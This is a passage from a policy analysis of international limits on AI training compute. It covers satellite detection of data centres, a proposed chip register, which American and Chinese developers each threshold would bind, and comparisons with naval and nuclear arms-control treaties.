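Monitoring known data centres gets more expensive as the limit falls, because there are more of them to monitor, but inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips still works at lower limits because few companies make them. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

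Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find because they look less unusual. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that few buildings of its size have. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also help less with smaller clusters. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s.

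The figure of 10,000 comes from one open analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this evidence is thin. It shows that detection is possible above 10 megawatts, but not that it fails at every smaller size, and intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Concealment would make data centres of any size harder to find.

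Sales records can narrow the search for hidden clusters. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million leading AI chips produced and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. One owner with a million chips as fast as H100s at a single site could reach 10^27 FLOP in 12 days, though a site that large would be extremely hard to miss.

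The satellite limit will also change as hardware improves, because cooling and power show how much electricity a data centre uses rather than how much it computes. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 10-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

### Registering every cluster above sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to regulate chips as well as training runs. Their draft defines a covered cluster as any group of chips that has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and whose chips are in one place, have a fast connection or work together on one task. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would count.

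Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the agreement's technical body a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified its destruction.

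The main advantage of a chip register is that officials would not have to notice a training run in progress. Any large group of chips outside a declared facility would be a violation, whatever its owner was doing with it. For its Thomson models, Thomson Reuters never had more than 368 B200 chips available, which equal about 840 H100s. Satellites would probably not have picked out a cluster of that size, yet in three weeks it completed a run 4.6 times larger than the draft's limit on post-training. A register would have to include the cluster, because 840 H100s is more than fifty times the sixteen-chip limit.

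The register is less effective against smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues consider it "somewhat impractical" to spend two years on a run of 10^24 FLOP, but they accept that people could reach the monitoring threshold on unregistered chips. The post-training limit also takes only weeks to reach. At those two levels, the draft depends on people obeying the law or on someone reporting those who don't.

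Small clusters would also be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues judge that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They chose a limit of sixteen chips partly because lower limits would be even less feasible, though they also suggest that officials might have to cut it to eight. For smaller sites they rely on domestic authorities, who can demand reports from owners, examine distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. This works best where the government wants to find the chips. If a government is hiding them, the draft provides for challenge inspections, protection for whistleblowers and each side's own intelligence gathering.

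Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the clusters that are easiest to find. Countries would declare sites above 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. But this would give governments more time to hide the rest. The paper cites as a precedent the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. If AI negotiators strictly followed that example and prohibited only what satellites can find, they would set a ban nearer 10^27 FLOP than 10^24, judging by the table above.

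## Which developers and countries each line binds

A ban on only the training runs large enough to detect by satellite would fall almost entirely on a few American companies. A lower compute limit would stop more developers in more countries, and each reduction would change how the United States and China share the burden.

### Who has trained above each line

Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, 26 came from American companies, four from Chinese ones, two from Mistral in France and one from Aramco in Saudi Arabia. A later Epoch AI table, which covers releases up to June 2026, adds Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. It also raises the estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26, which puts OpenAI above 10^26, and lowers the estimate for Grok-3 to 3.5 × 10^26. The table below combines both sources and lists the companies with at least one model above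 each line.

| Line (FLOP) | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia | ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Mistral, Aramco |
| 10^25 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Inflection, Nvidia | ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Huawei, Alibaba | Mistral, Aramco |
| 10^26 | OpenAI, xAI, possibly Anthropic | None known | None known |

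The row for 10^24 is probably incomplete, since dozens of models are above that line. The row for 10^26 is out of date, because most closed American models of 2026 have no estimate. The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI expects its "likely" estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth and its "speculative" ones within a factor of thirty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has a "likely" estimate of 9.7 × 10^24, so its true total could be anywhere from just under 10^24 to just under 10^26.

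Almost no developers outside the United States and China train at this scale. The two countries have nearly all estimated frontier training compute in 2026, according to a dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg that uses Epoch AI's data.

Chinese companies get more capability per unit of training compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 148.4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Grok 4, released six months earlier, took about 86 times as much compute and has a similar score of 147.1. A licensing rule set at 10^25 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5.

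### What each placement costs, and whom

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not currently constrain Chinese companies. A training run of that size would cost roughly $400 million in late 2026, and few Chinese developers spend on that scale. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). China also lacks the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

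A compute limit set just above the largest existing training run stops the leading developer first and leaves the others room to grow. If both countries had agreed never to exceed the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, xAI could not have gone further. Alibaba, starting from Qwen3-Max, could have kept growing its runs fivefold a year for a little over two years before reaching the limit, though it might not have been able to get enough chips. The developers' ranking by compute would have held at first, but the gap would then have closed.

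A ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would stop most frontier training in the United States but leave much of China's unaffected. American companies could not train another model the size of GPT-5, estimated at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek could train another the size of V4-Pro and keep improving it with better methods. Current estimates put nearly all of China's strongest open models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

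The MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 is the more even-handed of the two limits. DeepSeek would have to cut its next model's training compute to about a tenth of V4-Pro's, and OpenAI to about a sixty-sixth of GPT-5's. OpenAI's cut would be larger, but neither company could keep training models at its current scale. An American negotiator who wanted China to give something up might therefore prefer the stricter limit.

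The EU's duties at 10^25 fall mostly on developers from outside the EU. Mistral is the only developer in that row of the table from a member state. In March 2024, Clark predicted that Europe would regulate far more companies than it expected, and guessed that Mistral's Large model was above that threshold. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25.

### Exempting the models that already exist

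Unlike Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the MIRI draft exempts existing models, which gives negotiators something to offer the leading companies. The companies would keep their current income, and no rival could train a better model.

The exemption is less valuable to the leading developers because free models are close behind theirs. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. That is a gap of eight points on its index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If training stopped, closed developers' lead over models anyone can download would stay that size permanently. The small gap also makes a freeze more acceptable to countries with no large developer, such as Brazil or Kenya, because they would keep access to open models nearly as good as the best.

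Negotiators could keep companies from rushing out large runs before the treaty takes effect by exempting only models finished by a date in the past. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so no government could qualify by rushing a test. An early date would be highly disruptive in AI, though, because each month of negotiation would add models that companies had already sold to customers and would then have to withdraw.

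The NPT also shows the risk from countries that an exemption leaves out. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after signing and then withdrawing.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy that works exactly as well as the original. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, so inspectors could search every data centre in the world and still miss a copy stored elsewhere.

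Running a large open model is harder than storing it, because the parameters have to fit in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 would need about 35 of them. The MIRI draft's sixteen-chip limit applies to memory as well as speed, so officials could see most serious use of the largest open models even though they could never collect the weights. A user willing to accept very slow answers could still keep much of the model in ordinary computer memory. The limit also would not affect smaller models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which would fit on two H100s and scores higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index.

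### Arms limits based on existing stocks

For a century, governments have negotiated limits on weapons they already owned, and Scher and colleagues cite several of these treaties as precedents. They note that a precedent shows such a rule is feasible, but not that it works.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set its limits below existing fleets. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships, which the treaty listed by name. The limits were roughly proportional to the strength of the navies at the time, so the treaty preserved their ranking. Japan accepted a lower limit partly because the United States could have built far more ships than it did, and partly because the Americans and British agreed not to fortify some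 of their Pacific bases.

The naval negotiators faced a problem similar to that of existing AI models. The United States wanted to class Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and have it scrapped, but Japan refused and kept it. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

The five powers in the Washington Naval Treaty mostly kept to its battleship limits until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Meanwhile, navies spent heavily on 10,000-ton cruisers, which were just small enough not to count as capital ships. Companies could respond to a compute ban in a similar way, by spending on training runs just below the limit or on running models for longer on each question.

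SALT I, the 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze each side's missile launchers near their existing numbers. Neither country could start building additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July, about five weeks after signing. The Soviet Union kept more of these launchers, about 1,600 to the United States' 1,054. The United States kept its advantage in bombers and in missiles with several warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Both governments observed the freeze, and when it expired in 1977 each said it would continue to do so. But both kept fitting more warheads to their missiles, so their arsenals grew within the limit. Similarly, better training methods let developers build more capable models without crossing a fixed compute line.

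The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 comes closest to the MIRI draft in form. It limited new underground tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not restrict existing weapons. Both countries had already tested much larger devices and kept warheads above the limit in service. The cap applied from 31 March 1976, nearly 21 months after signing, and the United States used the interval to conduct several tests of around a megaton.

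The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether Soviet nuclear tests stayed within the limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Washington accused the Soviets of likely violations in the 1980s, but many seismologists thought American estimates overstated the size of Soviet explosions because the rock at the Soviet test site carried shock waves better. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better measurement. A government trying to infer a rival's training compute from a model's scores would face a similar dispute, with much less reliable measurements.

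START I, signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each under the treaty's counting rules. Scher and colleagues note that this meant phasing out more than 4,000. Real totals could exceed 6,000 because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. Both sides reached the limits by the end of 2001, and the treaty ran until 2009. The ceilings were equal, but the treaty also halved the Soviet force of heavy missiles, which particularly suited the United States.

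### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI proposals limit each training run but, unlike the Washington treaty, set no total for each country. A government with more chips can therefore do more runs of the permitted size. If American companies could do sixteen runs for every Chinese one, Chinese companies would stay behind even under an equal limit per run.

Arms treaties limited ships and missiles that governments owned, whereas a few companies hold most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. An American president who signed a training ban would therefore be giving up private companies' investment.

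An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy magazine, identifies a deeper difference between arms treaties and limits on AI. Some strategic arms treaties rested partly on parity: each side could destroy the other and knew that a few more missiles would not change this, so giving them up carried little risk. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the leader has no comparable reason to hold back.

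The article also draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some weapons are easier to limit than others. A missile silo is large, fixed and useless for anything else, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI cluster is somewhere in between. It is big and draws a lot of power, but the same chips may be used for commercial services, intelligence analysis and forbidden training, and an inspector checking for forbidden training may learn about the other uses.

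### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Much of the American debate in 2026 concerned limits the United States might adopt alone. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Scher and colleagues conclude that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They think a joint US-Chinese pause that was not enforced in other countries might last a couple of years before developers in a third country caught up.

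ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead because Chinese companies get much of their speed from following others. They train on the answers of American models, buy datasets months later at a fraction of the price, and adopt methods that others have already paid to prove. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

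That figure comes largely from the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on past trends. Distillation lets the Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the estimate has wide error bars, but it is consistent with growth rates elsewhere in this literature. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, a sixteenfold advantage equals about a year of progress.

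By the same arithmetic, each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, since sixteen is four doublings. Giving up half their compute would cut American companies' seven-month lead to about four months, and giving up three-quarters would nearly erase it. ChinaTalk estimates that the real lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. Slower American progress would also give followers less to copy. On these numbers, a moderate slowdown looks survivable, but stopping while the best American models are still on sale for others to learn from looks much riskier.

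ChinaTalk also considers having American companies wait longer to release finished models. Chinese companies would then wait about as many extra months for new material as American customers would, so the gap might stay the same or widen. The delay would not slow the growth of capability inside the laboratories.

How much this matters depends on whether American companies can stop others from copying their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If those results last, Chinese companies have already lost much of the benefit of copying American models, and American restraint has become less risky. ChinaTalk doubts they will last. A model writing software on a customer's computer has to show its code and most of its actions,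 and coding is where Chinese companies seem to have copied most.

None of this gives the leading country a reason to sign an agreement. War on the Rocks considers a milder bargain than a ban, in which the United States and China would declare training runs above some compute line in advance and let each other monitor them. Each would get warning of the other's progress, which a country that was behind would welcome. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would give up surprise and get nothing in return. The bargain makes most sense while neither side knows whether a lead will last, and while an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy is worth.

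Monitoring has a drawback even then, because logs that show a training run stayed below a limit can also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where it runs short. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a seismologist, and each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The two sides settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

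In a reporting agreement, the compute line determines which developers must report and what they must disclose. With a line at 10^26 operations, American companies would declare their largest training runs, while Chinese companies, based on public estimates, might declare none. A line at 10^24 would require disclosures from both countries, and inspectors would see many more laboratories in each.
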